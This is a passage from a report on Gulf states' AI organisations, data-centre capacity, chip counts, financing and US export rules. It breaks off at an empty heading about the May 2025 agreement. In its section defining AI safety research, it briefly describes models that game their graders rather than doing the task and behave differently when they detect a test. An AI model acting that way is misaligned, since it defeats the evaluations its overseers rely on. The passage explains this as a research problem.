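# Gulf states as emerging centers of AI safety research and compute

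## The three states, their AI organisations and the terms used

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are hereditary monarchies on the Arabian side of the Gulf that grew rich by exporting oil and natural gas. Over the past decade their governments have put part of that wealth into artificial intelligence (AI): data centres, companies that build or finance AI models, and universities. All three belong to the Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of six states whose other members, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman, have smaller AI plans. The bloc has no common AI programme. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, found that the governments were acting independently, had broadly similar strategies and may be competing with one another.

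### Why the governments want AI and what they offer

Oil and gas revenue pays for the Gulf states' AI effort, and dependence on that revenue is also a reason for it. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a primer for the Middle East Institute in Washington, describes AI as a hedge against oil bringing in less money and influence. Alexander adds a domestic motive, which is that AI could partly replace the many low-skilled foreign workers on whom Gulf economies depend. Data centres also give the region's energy producers a new customer.

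The governments also want standing abroad. Soliman argues that a state able to sell both cheap oil and cheap computing will carry more weight with larger powers. For now that ambition depends on Washington, because Nvidia, an American company, makes nearly all the specialised chips that AI needs, and the US government decides through export licences which foreign buyers may have them. The UAE and Saudi Arabia therefore regard close work with Washington and American firms as critical, according to AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*, a 2025 analysis from a research institute on the Gulf. For decades the Gulf states supplied oil in exchange for American military protection. Soliman expects a second bargain beside this one, in which Gulf states adopt American chips, cloud software and security rules, and the United States gains allies and customers without new sites to defend.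 The expectation that there would be no new sites to defend soon looked doubtful. Soliman published on 26 February 2026, and two days later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which struck American-run data centres in the Gulf.

The three states offer capital, energy, land and quick decisions. Alexander puts the bloc's capital outflows in 2024 at $313 billion, or 13% of its output, and the holdings of its sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) at over $5 trillion. Electricity is cheap and plentiful, while grids in Europe are already stretched. Desert land is easy to find, and Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital, plans one data-centre campus of about ten square miles. Permits come fast because a few senior royals and officials can approve a project, although Alexander warns that the same concentration of power sometimes leads to unproductive investment or overnight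 policy reversals. Water is scarcer, and Soliman reports that Saudi data centres alone used 15 billion litres in a year.

### Chips, power and models

An AI chip is a processor built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first designed to draw images on screens. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of these chips. People in the field call this processing capacity *compute*, and usually measure a site's size by the electrical power its computers can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Alexander estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more.

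Compute is used for training and inference. Training creates a model from data by using chips to adjust billions of numbers, over weeks or months, until the model predicts the data well. Inference runs the finished model each time someone uses it. Training can happen wherever there are enough chips and power, but inference benefits from being near users because distance delays the answer. Soliman therefore counts the Gulf's position between Europe, Asia and Africa as an asset.

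A model's weights are the numbers produced by training. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without the developer's permission. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, but the companies with the strongest models mostly keep theirs private. Many of the models in this report are large language models, which learn from text and can write, answer questions and produce computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. In late 2026, American companies make the leading frontier models, and the Gulf's own models are not among them.

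### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, and its main AI organisations are in Abu Dhabi. The biggest is G42, a company that builds language models and AI applications, invests in data centres and, by AGSI's count, employs 20,000 people. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls and chairs it. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

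G42 began in 2018 under the sheikh's Royal Group. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, bought a stake in 2020, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake bought one for $800 million in 2021, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. Microsoft invested in April 2024. By then, ThePrint reported, G42 had sold its investments in China and begun to remove Chinese hardware because US officials distrusted its Chinese connections. Microsoft did not disclose the size of its stake, and G42 seldom publishes such figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much each owner holds.

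Writers on the region disagree about what kind of company G42 is. Alexander treats it as a private company, AGSI calls it "state-linked" and Soliman treats it as a sovereign champion. Its board is a better guide than these labels. The directors include Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala; Brad Smith, Microsoft's president; and Egon Durban of Silver Lake, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. The American share may grow. In July 2026 the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to US investors.

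Core42 is the G42 subsidiary that sells cloud computing and AI services to governments and companies. Khazna, which G42 and MGX own together, operates most of the UAE's data centres. MGX is an investment firm that Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024, when AI had begun to cost more than a private company could raise. It buys stakes in AI developers, including competing ones, and in data centres in the UAE and abroad. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* gives MGX's target as over $100 billion in assets, though Soliman calls it a $100 billion firm.

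Two other bodies do research. The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the Abu Dhabi government and makes the Falcon family of models, including Falcon Arabic and Falcon-H1, both from 2025. The state-backed Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), founded in 2019, was the first graduate university devoted to AI. Its models include K2 Think, which it developed with G42 and which works through a problem in steps before answering. K2 Think was openly released in September 2025.

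### Saudi Arabia

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN in May 2025 as a single company for data centres, cloud services, models and applications. On 1 November 2026 Aramco, the national oil company, completed its purchase of 49% of HUMAIN, and PIF kept 51%. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, as well as AI, computing and digital assets (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*). The Saudi state controls both shareholders, so the deal brought in no independent owner.

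HUMAIN is preparing to sell shares to the public, but in September it had not set a date or size for the offering, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, linked HUMAIN's search for outside capital to tighter government spending and thought the company could struggle to find customers. HUMAIN's plan to reach 3 GW of data-centre capacity by 2030 depends on outside capital.

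HUMAIN's main model is ALLaM, an Arabic language model that it took over from the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA). The kingdom created SDAIA in 2019 to lead both the regulation and the development of AI, so until the handover the regulator was also building the national model. The third organisation, King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), is a state-funded graduate research university on the Red Sea coast. AI is one of several fields it covers.

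### Qatar

Although Qatar began AI research early, it was late to set up a national AI company. The money comes from the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), a sovereign wealth fund. The country's ruler established the fund in 2005, and it answers to a state council on economic affairs, according to *Qatar Investment Authority*, a profile by the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds. The tracking firm Global SWF puts the QIA's assets at $580 billion, according to The New Arab's *Qatar wealth fund plans to invest in new venture capital funds*.

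In December 2025 QIA launched Qai, the national AI company, to develop, operate and invest in AI infrastructure at home and abroad (Qatar's Government Communications Office, *Qatar launches Qai to power its global AI ambitions*). The next day Brookfield (2025), a Canadian investment group, announced a $20 billion joint venture with Qai for the same purpose. In September 2026 QIA moved Qai into a new division, Doha Investment, along with Qatar Airways and Qatar National Bank (Sergie, 2026, *Qatar Investment Authority consolidates domestic portfolio*). Qai's projects so far include GPU equipment that it is installing with MEEZA, a Qatari data-centre operator, and a site beside the Drax power station in northern England. *Qai builds strong global AI partnerships through major UK data centre project* (The Peninsula, 2026) describes the English site as a planned expansion.

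Qatar Foundation, a non-profit organisation, established the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) in 2010, fifteen years before Qai. QCRI operates within Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha. It built Fanar, the Arabic model that Qatar's prime minister unveiled in December 2024.

### Main dates up to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The UAE founds MBZUAI. Saudi Arabia creates SDAIA. |
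| March 2024 | Abu Dhabi launches MGX. |
| April 2024 | Microsoft announces a $1.5 billion investment in G42. |
| December 2024 | Qatar unveils Fanar. |
| May 2025 | PIF launches HUMAIN. President Donald Trump tours the Gulf, and Abu Dhabi announces a 5 GW data-centre campus. |
| October 2025 | The US government reportedly licenses Nvidia to ship advanced chips to American customers in the UAE. |
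| December 2025 | Qatar launches Qai, which forms a $20 billion venture with Brookfield. |
| 28 February 2026 | The US-Israeli war on Iran begins. Iranian retaliation reaches data centres in the Gulf. |
| September 2026 | QIA moves Qai into Doha Investment. |
| November 2026 | Aramco completes its purchase of 49% of HUMAIN. |

### What counts as AI safety research

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to measure and limit severe harm from them. It has four kinds, which need different people and access.

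Research on model safeguards is meant to stop models from helping people cause harm. A developer trains the model to refuse requests such as help with a weapon, adds a separate program that screens questions and answers, and then pays people to try to get past both. Outsiders can do much of this research on models with published weights. Refusal training is weak on these models, because anyone who has the weights can undo it with further training.

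Dangerous capability evaluations test what a model could do if misused. Testers might have it try to break into a simulated company network, or compare how far novices get with a laboratory task with and without its help. The results inform decisions about release. A frontier safety framework is a published policy that requires stronger safeguards before the developer deploys a model that passes a given threshold. A fair test of a frontier model usually requires a version that does not refuse requests, and if the model's weights are secret, only the developer can supply one.

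Alignment research deals with the model's own aims. Training rewards behaviour that looks good to a human or automated grader, so a model can learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. Interpretability research is closely related and tries to trace how a model arrives at an answer inside the network. Most interpretability research requires the model's weights.

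AI governance research covers laws, technical standards, audits, agreements between states, and ways of checking that companies and governments comply. It needs lawyers and political scientists as much as engineers, and very little compute.

Gulf announcements tend to use looser terms. The Qatari statement on Qai promises "secure and trusted technologies" but does not mention dangerous capabilities or alignment. Hamad Bin Khalifa University's *HBKU and Qai to advance AI research and capability building* gives the joint research topic as "trust in AI", which could equally mean accuracy, privacy, national control over data or any of the four kinds above.

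### Hosting chips, owning a model, making models safe

Such language makes it easy to confuse three things that a country can have separately. The first is chips located in the country. At Abu Dhabi's planned campus, G42 and its American partners will own and operate separate data centres, and an American operator there can run American models for customers elsewhere. The host country gains investment and some bargaining power, but the models belong to others.

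Gulf institutions own Falcon, ALLaM and Fanar, and can retrain them or publish their weights as they choose. A country doesn't need a national computing company to own a model. QCRI had Fanar a year before Qai existed, and Qai will not build a large language model of its own, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Qatar Launches Sovereign AI Firm Qai to Strengthen National Technology Strategy* (2025).

A government testing body can employ people who know how to make models safe without owning a data centre or a model, and a country with plenty of both may employ hardly any such people. Chips and home-grown models help them practise, but the skill to test, align and secure the most capable systems usually comes from working on those systems directly, which requires permission from the companies that build them.

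## How much computing power the Gulf has, and who uses it

The Gulf has far less computing power than it plans to build. The plans would make it one of the largest places in the world to run AI. Abu Dhabi's campus is meant to reach 5 GW, and HUMAIN wants more than 6 GW in Saudi Arabia by 2034. In early December 2026, builders had finished the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, but engineers were only starting to test it. HUMAIN's campus at Neom, a new development on the Red Sea, was about a year from opening. Qatar's new data centres totalled tens of megawatts.

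| Country | Announced | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, including the 1 GW Stargate UAE (May 2025); 200 MW campus in Al-Ain (December 2026) | First 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus, buildings finished and tests starting (December 2026); 100 MW in Ajman, close to handover (December 2026) | None of the Abu Dhabi campus (December 2026) |
| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN: 3 GW by 2030 (November 2026), more than 6 GW by 2034 (September 2026) | Neom campus, 360 MW planned, first phase due in late 2027 (October 2026) | 467 MW in data centres of every kind (first quarter of 2026) |
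| Qatar | About 44 MW at three MEEZA sites (August 2026) | 20 MW at a Syntys site (November 2026); another 7.5 MW at Syntys (January 2026) | 26 MW at Syntys (January 2026), plus MEEZA's five data centres (December 2026) |

The figures for Saudi Arabia and Qatar in the operating column overstate their AI computing power, because they include ordinary data centres that store files and run websites and office software. AI chips fill only part of that space. The UAE has older data centres too, most of them Khazna's, and American cloud companies run others in the Gulf.

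### From announcement to working data centre

Many Gulf projects are first announced as framework agreements, which state an intention but usually don't oblige anyone to build. In December 2026 a UAE firm, Centix Global AI, signed one for the Al-Ain campus, according to MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026). Before anyone can run a model at such a site, the developer needs land with a power supply, financing, American approval for the chips, delivery of the chips and a paying customer. These rarely arrive in that order, because lenders prefer projects that have a signed tenant, and tenants prefer sites whose chips are already approved.

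Land for data centres is easy to find in the Gulf, but power gets harder to supply as they grow. The Abu Dhabi campus will draw on nuclear, solar and gas plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). At full size it could use as much electricity as a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). At that rate, the first 200 MW would add only about 1%, which a national grid can absorb easily. The later phases will need new power stations.

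At Alexander's estimate of $10 billion to $20 billion or more per gigawatt, 5 GW would cost $50 billion to $100 billion or more. A smaller Qatari project offers a rough check. Telecompaper's *Meeza obtains QAR 2 bln more funding to boost data centre capacity* reported that the data-centre operator MEEZA borrowed 1.6 billion riyals (about $440 million) from a local bank for an expansion of about 44 MW. That is about $10 million per megawatt, the bottom of Alexander's range.

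US approval limits how many chips the Gulf can import. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, a Blackwell model, to each of G42 and HUMAIN (Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). Since July 2026 approved organisations in the UAE have had easier access, but Saudi buyers do not yet have the same access.

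After approval, the buyer still has to pay for the chips, the chipmaker has to ship them, and crews have to install them with their networks and cooling. Engineers then run the power and cooling systems under load to find faults before customers arrive, a step called commissioning.

The capacity promised in an announcement can be smaller than it sounds. When HUMAIN and the American chipmaker AMD agreed on a $10 billion collaboration in 2025, AMD expected it to activate "multi-exaflop capacity by early 2026". An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, which a few hundred current AI chips can reach, so several exaflops could mean a couple of thousand chips, or well under 10 MW. In August 2026 Saudi Arabia was again expanding its AI capacity with AMD, and with the network company Cisco, according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026).

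### The Abu Dhabi campus

G42 is building the campus. President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended its unveiling on 15 May 2025. The official reason for the location was that nearly half the world's people live within 3,200 km of it. The largest named part is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for which Nvidia is to supply GB300 chips. Stargate is OpenAI's name for its biggest data-centre projects.

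TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the developers still expected the first phase to be working before the end of the year. In December, Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 MW. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site was only then entering commissioning. A photo caption in Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) describes the first phase as complete, which is true of the buildings. Nagraj also reported that Khazna was about to deliver a separate 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman, one of the smaller emirates.

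Two large buildings in nineteen months is fast, especially since part of the work took place during a war. People familiar with the project told the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah that state-backed companies kept building after taking measures to protect their workers (*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, 2026). But at 200 MW every nineteen months, the 5 GW campus would take about forty years. Khazna is already mobilising for the next phase, and it will have to build many phases at once.

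### How many chips a megawatt holds

A GB300 chip draws up to about 1.4 kilowatts. The supporting processors, memory and network equipment, plus cooling and electrical losses, roughly double that, so a data centre needs nearly 3 kilowatts per chip. One megawatt therefore powers about 350 chips. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would power about 70,000 chips, all of Stargate UAE 350,000, and the 5 GW campus 1.75 million.

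HUMAIN's most recent plan, announced in October 2026, is to deploy around 27,000 Nvidia GPUs and develop up to 84 MW for them. That is about 320 chips per megawatt, some 8% fewer than the rule of thumb. At HUMAIN's density, the first 200 MW would hold about 64,000 chips and the full campus 1.6 million. The two estimates are close enough that either can be used, and the gap probably reflects how each developer counts cooling and spare capacity.

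In May 2025 Nvidia projected that HUMAIN would build up to 500 MW of capacity over five years, "powered by several hundred thousand" of Nvidia's most advanced GPUs. By either conversion method, 500 MW can power only 160,000 to 175,000 Blackwell chips. The two figures are inconsistent unless the 500 MW excluded cooling and other overheads.

By the same arithmetic, the chips approved for export to G42 and HUMAIN would use about 100 to 110 MW at each company. The chips that the US authorised for G42 in November 2025 would therefore have filled about half of the buildings that Khazna has just finished. American tenants can also bring in chips under their own permissions.

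These numbers apply to one generation of chips. Newer chips tend to draw more power each but do more work per watt. A campus that opens in stages until the 2030s will therefore probably have fewer than 1.75 million chips, but much more computing power than that number suggests today.

### Comparison with American clusters

In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, which is owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, 2026). One tenant in the United States has therefore leased twice the capacity planned for the whole Abu Dhabi campus. By December the two companies were discussing putting about 300 MW of OpenAI's own chips in a single data centre (Emirates 24|7, *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*, 2026). That is 1.5 times the capacity Khazna has finished on the Abu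 Dhabi campus.

Researchers compare clusters of different chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. A GB300 does roughly two and a half times the work of an H100, so the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, fully equipped, would amount to 160,000 to 175,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects about 5.1 million for one American site in the last quarter of 2028. That is around thirty times as many, and more than the 4 to 4.4 million that the entire 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus would provide if G42 filled it with Blackwell chips. The New Mexico site is also still under construction, but its planned date is nearer than the full campus's.

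The computing power operating in the Gulf today is almost certainly not enough to train a frontier model in a competitive time. The Abu Dhabi buildings are not yet in service, Saudi Arabia's 467 MW is spread over data centres used mostly for other work, and Qatar's sites are too small.

The Gulf's capacity to train large models will grow when the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi is full. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained Grok 4, one of the leading models of mid-2025, on a cluster of about 200,000 chips, most of them from the H100 generation. A tenant in Abu Dhabi could train a similar model in somewhat more time. Developers have since moved to larger clusters, so by 2027 a site of this size will suit inference, research experiments and training runs below the very largest. Very few countries outside the United States and China will have a comparable site, but only the tenant will be able to decide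 what to train on it.

### HUMAIN's build-out

HUMAIN's announced plans grew much faster than its data centres. In May 2025 it planned to build 500 MW of capacity over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. Six months later, at an investment forum in Washington, HUMAIN and Nvidia raised the plan to as many as 600,000 chips over three years. That total includes chips for sites in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*, so not all of them would be in Saudi Arabia.

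At the same forum, HUMAIN and xAI agreed to build a network of Saudi data centres around a flagship site of more than 500 MW, starting with the 18,000 chips from the May plan (company statement, *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*). Tech Africa News (2025) reported another plan from the forum, for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, to deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in a dedicated "AI Zone" in Riyadh. At HUMAIN's power use per chip, those GPUs would need about 467 MW, which happens to match the combined capacity of all data centres in Saudi Arabia in early 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021.

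The October 2026 plan is for 27,000 chips, under 5% of the 600,000, and its smaller size makes it more believable. Work on the first phases was to begin in the last quarter of 2026, with large-scale deployments to follow from mid-2027. If these chips come on top of xAI's 18,000, the two projects together need 45,000, which is 10,000 more than Washington authorised for HUMAIN in November 2025.

HUMAIN's targets for 2030 also differ. In September 2026 Hancock gave its roadmap as 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034. In November the company gave a figure of 3 GW of AI data-centre capacity by 2030. The larger number may include cooling and other overheads, or HUMAIN may have raised its target. The company also said the war had not delayed it.

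The projects of known size are the Neom campus, the October programme with Nvidia, the xAI flagship and a 250 MW programme with a state lender. Together they add up to about 1.2 GW if none of them overlap. That is about 40% of the 3 GW target, with four years left to reach it.

### Who pays for it

On 9 November 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund, a Saudi state lender, signed financing agreements with HUMAIN worth 2.5 billion riyals, or $667 million (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). The money is for GPUs and power infrastructure, including substations and grid connections. Chips are normally the most expensive part of an AI data centre, so most of the money will probably go to GPUs.

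The agreements are the first under a January framework that offered up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW, or $4.8 million per megawatt. That is less than half of Alexander's lowest estimate, by which HUMAIN will have to find at least another $1.3 billion for those 250 MW. The financing is a step forward, but it comes from the Saudi state, so it does not show that private lenders will take the risk.

In September HUMAIN was seeking $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a data-centre fund. If it raises the full amount, the fund, the November financing and Aramco's cash will total about $5.8 billion. Alexander estimates that building 3 GW would cost $30 billion to $60 billion. PIF can add more money, and tenants such as xAI and AWS may pay for their own chips, but the shortfall is still very large.

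The other route is a stock-market listing. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in October 2025 that he aimed to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Kurt Davis Jr, who advises on debt and capital at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that a listing would bring permanent capital and cheaper borrowing. The difficulty, he said, is that in 2029 HUMAIN would be halfway through construction, with most of its spending still to come. PIF has told the companies it owns to draw less on state money.

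Soliman told Hancock that G42 and HUMAIN have another reason to seek outside capital, and possibly American majority owners: they hope it will preserve their access to American chips. If he is right, the search for investors would continue even if the Saudi government had ample money.

### The November worries about Nvidia

Nearly all these plans depend on Nvidia's chips, so trouble at the company would quickly affect Riyadh and Abu Dhabi. Jensen Huang has been the public face of Nvidia's sales to governments and knows Gulf leaders personally.

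Existing contracts look safe. Soliman pointed out that G42's and HUMAIN's deals rest on agreements between governments, though he thought losing Huang would weaken the momentum. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to compliance and make fewer splashy announcements. Fewer announcements would not harm data centres that already have customers and permits.

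Tighter US chip controls are the greater danger. The scandal gave members of Congress who want them a new argument, and they pressed to add several bills imposing them to the annual defence legislation. HUMAIN is more exposed than G42 because Saudi Arabia has not received the easier terms that the US gave the UAE in July. AMD gives the kingdom a second supplier, but it is also American and needs the same government's permission to export its chips.

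### Qatar's data centres

Qatar's capacity is small. Syntys, the data-centre company of the Qatari telecoms group Ooredoo, had 26 MW live in the country after it bought two sites in January 2026, and another 7.5 MW was under development at those sites (Ooredoo (2026)). In November Syntys broke ground on a 20 MW data centre for cloud and AI customers (MEED, *Syntys breaks ground on 20MW Qatar data centre* (2026)).

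MEEZA, the other main operator, runs five data centres and plans three more, which account for the 44 MW it borrowed for. In September it awarded a contract worth over 500 million riyals (about $137 million) to build its newest one in two phases, according to a Gulf Times report (2026). Excluding MEEZA's existing five, all of this comes to less than 100 MW, half the size of the first stage in Abu Dhabi. Even if Blackwell chips used all of that power, it would support only about 31,000 of them.

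Qai's own chips in Qatar will go into one of MEEZA's existing buildings. Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026) describes an "initial deployment" of the newest GPUs for businesses that want their data to stay under Qatari law. Qai's chief operating officer said using MEEZA's space would let the company start serving customers quickly. He also spoke of installing "the most advanced chipset compatible with the data centre infrastructure", which suggests that the building, as well as the budget, limited its choice of chips. The newest chips need more power and cooling per rack than many older data centres can provide.

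The largest project with Qatari money is in England. Qai's joint venture with Brookfield is to provide capital for a data centre of more than 1 GW beside the Drax power station, according to MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026). It would be at least ten times the size of everything in Qatar's own pipeline, and The Peninsula presents it as part of Qai's international strategy. Qatar would receive a share of the returns, but British planners and regulators would have authority over the site. As a small country within range of Iranian missiles, Qatar has an obvious reason to invest abroad, but the project adds nothing to its domestic computing power.

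### Who rents the capacity

Most of the Gulf's new capacity is for foreign companies. The 2025 launch terms reserved computing at the Abu Dhabi campus for American hyperscalers (companies that run the largest cloud data centres) and approved cloud providers. OpenAI is the main customer for Stargate UAE. Al-Eqtisadiah listed reliance on partners such as OpenAI among the risks to the Gulf's projects, and OpenAI has far larger sites at home to fall back on.

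Saudi Arabia has fewer named customers, and their commitments vary in strength. xAI plans to use its site to train future Grok models and run them for users. Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, signed a preliminary agreement in October 2026 for up to 50 MW at Neom, becoming the campus's first customer (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026)). Even if Nebius takes the full amount, 310 of the planned 360 MW will still need customers.

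HUMAIN has also promised 50 of the 84 MW in its October programme to an American customer it did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

HUMAIN is also trying to create customers. Amin said in 2026 that its planned venture fund, of $10 billion or more, would invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. This could fill data centres, but a customer that pays partly with HUMAIN's investment is weaker evidence of demand than one that pays from its own sales. HUMAIN will also resell AWS services under its partnership with Amazon, in which the two companies plan to invest more than $5 billion in infrastructure, services and training (Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025)).

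The computing power left for local users is harder to count. HUMAIN's October programme leaves them at most 34 MW, or about 11,000 chips, and other foreign customers may take some of that. In the UAE, G42 can buy chips in its own name and use them for its own models or rent them out through Core42. Qatar's MEEZA leases space to both foreign and local customers. In December 2026 it agreed to provide 3.6 MW to an unnamed global cloud company for 444 million riyals, about $122 million (Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal*), while Qai's chips nearby are for businesses under Qatari jurisdiction.

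Local users may not need much more computing power. Models such as ALLaM and Fanar are far smaller than frontier models, and 11,000 Blackwell chips would be more than enough to retrain them. A much larger set of chips rented by OpenAI or xAI doesn't help these models.

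## How US export rules decide who may receive AI chips

US law determines whether AI chips may be sent to the Gulf, regardless of who rents the computing power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US government power over exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers between parties within a single foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules under the act.

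### Why the rules reach chips made abroad

Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips, and many of those chips never enter the United States. BIS still regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign factories make with American software, technology or equipment. Every leading chip factory uses at least one of these. A Gulf buyer can't avoid the rule by choosing AMD over Nvidia, because AMD depends on the same factories. BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach when it rewrote other parts of its chip rules in November 2026, according to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

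Chinese chips are the obvious alternative to American ones, but BIS has tried to make using them risky. In May 2025 it warned that using certain Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, could violate US export controls and bring heavy penalties, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

### How a licensing decision works

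The exporter, usually the chipmaker or the company that builds the servers, first classifies the product. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists the relevant control numbers: 3A090 for AI chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them, and a set of numbers with the suffix ".z" for related equipment. Under 3A090 and 4A090, the letter "a" marks the strongest products and "b" weaker ones.

BIS measures a chip's strength mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The top category starts at 4,800 and also includes some chips below that threshold that have high performance for their size. The Blackwell chips in the Gulf states' plans are far above 4,800.

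Whether a chip needs an export licence also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and a country can be in several at once. Group A holds partners, and its most favoured part, A:5, includes most NATO members and Japan. Group D holds countries that raise a particular concern: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Since late 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country is also in A:5 or in a second tier of partners, A:6. The Gulf states came under this requirement because they are in D:4.

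Then the exporter checks who will receive the chips (the "ultimate consignee") and who will use them (the "end users"), which can be different companies. Exports to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau need a licence wherever the company operates, so the rule covers a Chinese firm's Dubai branch. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that this requirement had never lapsed, after exporters had begun to doubt it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

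Part 744 of the rules also bars unlicensed exports for certain purposes, such as weapons programmes, even when the product and destination country would not otherwise require a licence.

If any check shows that a licence is required, the exporter looks for a licence exception, a standing permission for a class of transactions. The most valuable one for close allies is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers many military, space and industrial goods if the exporter and recipient meet conditions on certification, notification and records. If no exception fits, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments can also review the application before BIS approves it, refuses it or approves it with conditions. Licence conditions give the US government a say in how a foreign data centre is run, but they don't apply to buyers who need no licence.

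### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its final days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving the best chips to countries and companies that accepted security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Close allies could buy almost freely, arms-embargoed countries could buy almost nothing, and all other countries, including all the Gulf states, faced a cap. The default cap per country was a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million through 2027, about 50,000 H100s, though companies that passed security vetting could exceed it. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced models.

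Exporters were to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, as President Trump began his Gulf tour, BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Chip companies and allied governments had protested against the rule.

The announcement did little for the Gulf. BIS still required licences for exports to the countries where they had been needed before, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. It also left the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement in the regulations for another eighteen months but didn't enforce most of it. In practice, an exporter could ship to Poland without the licence that the regulations still formally required, but needed one to ship to Abu Dhabi.

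The administration never issued the replacement, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress on 14 July 2026 that it no longer planned to. BIS formally removed the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), where it noted that the rule had never been enforced. The removal also ended the control on model weights.

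### The May 2025 agreement and the November approvals

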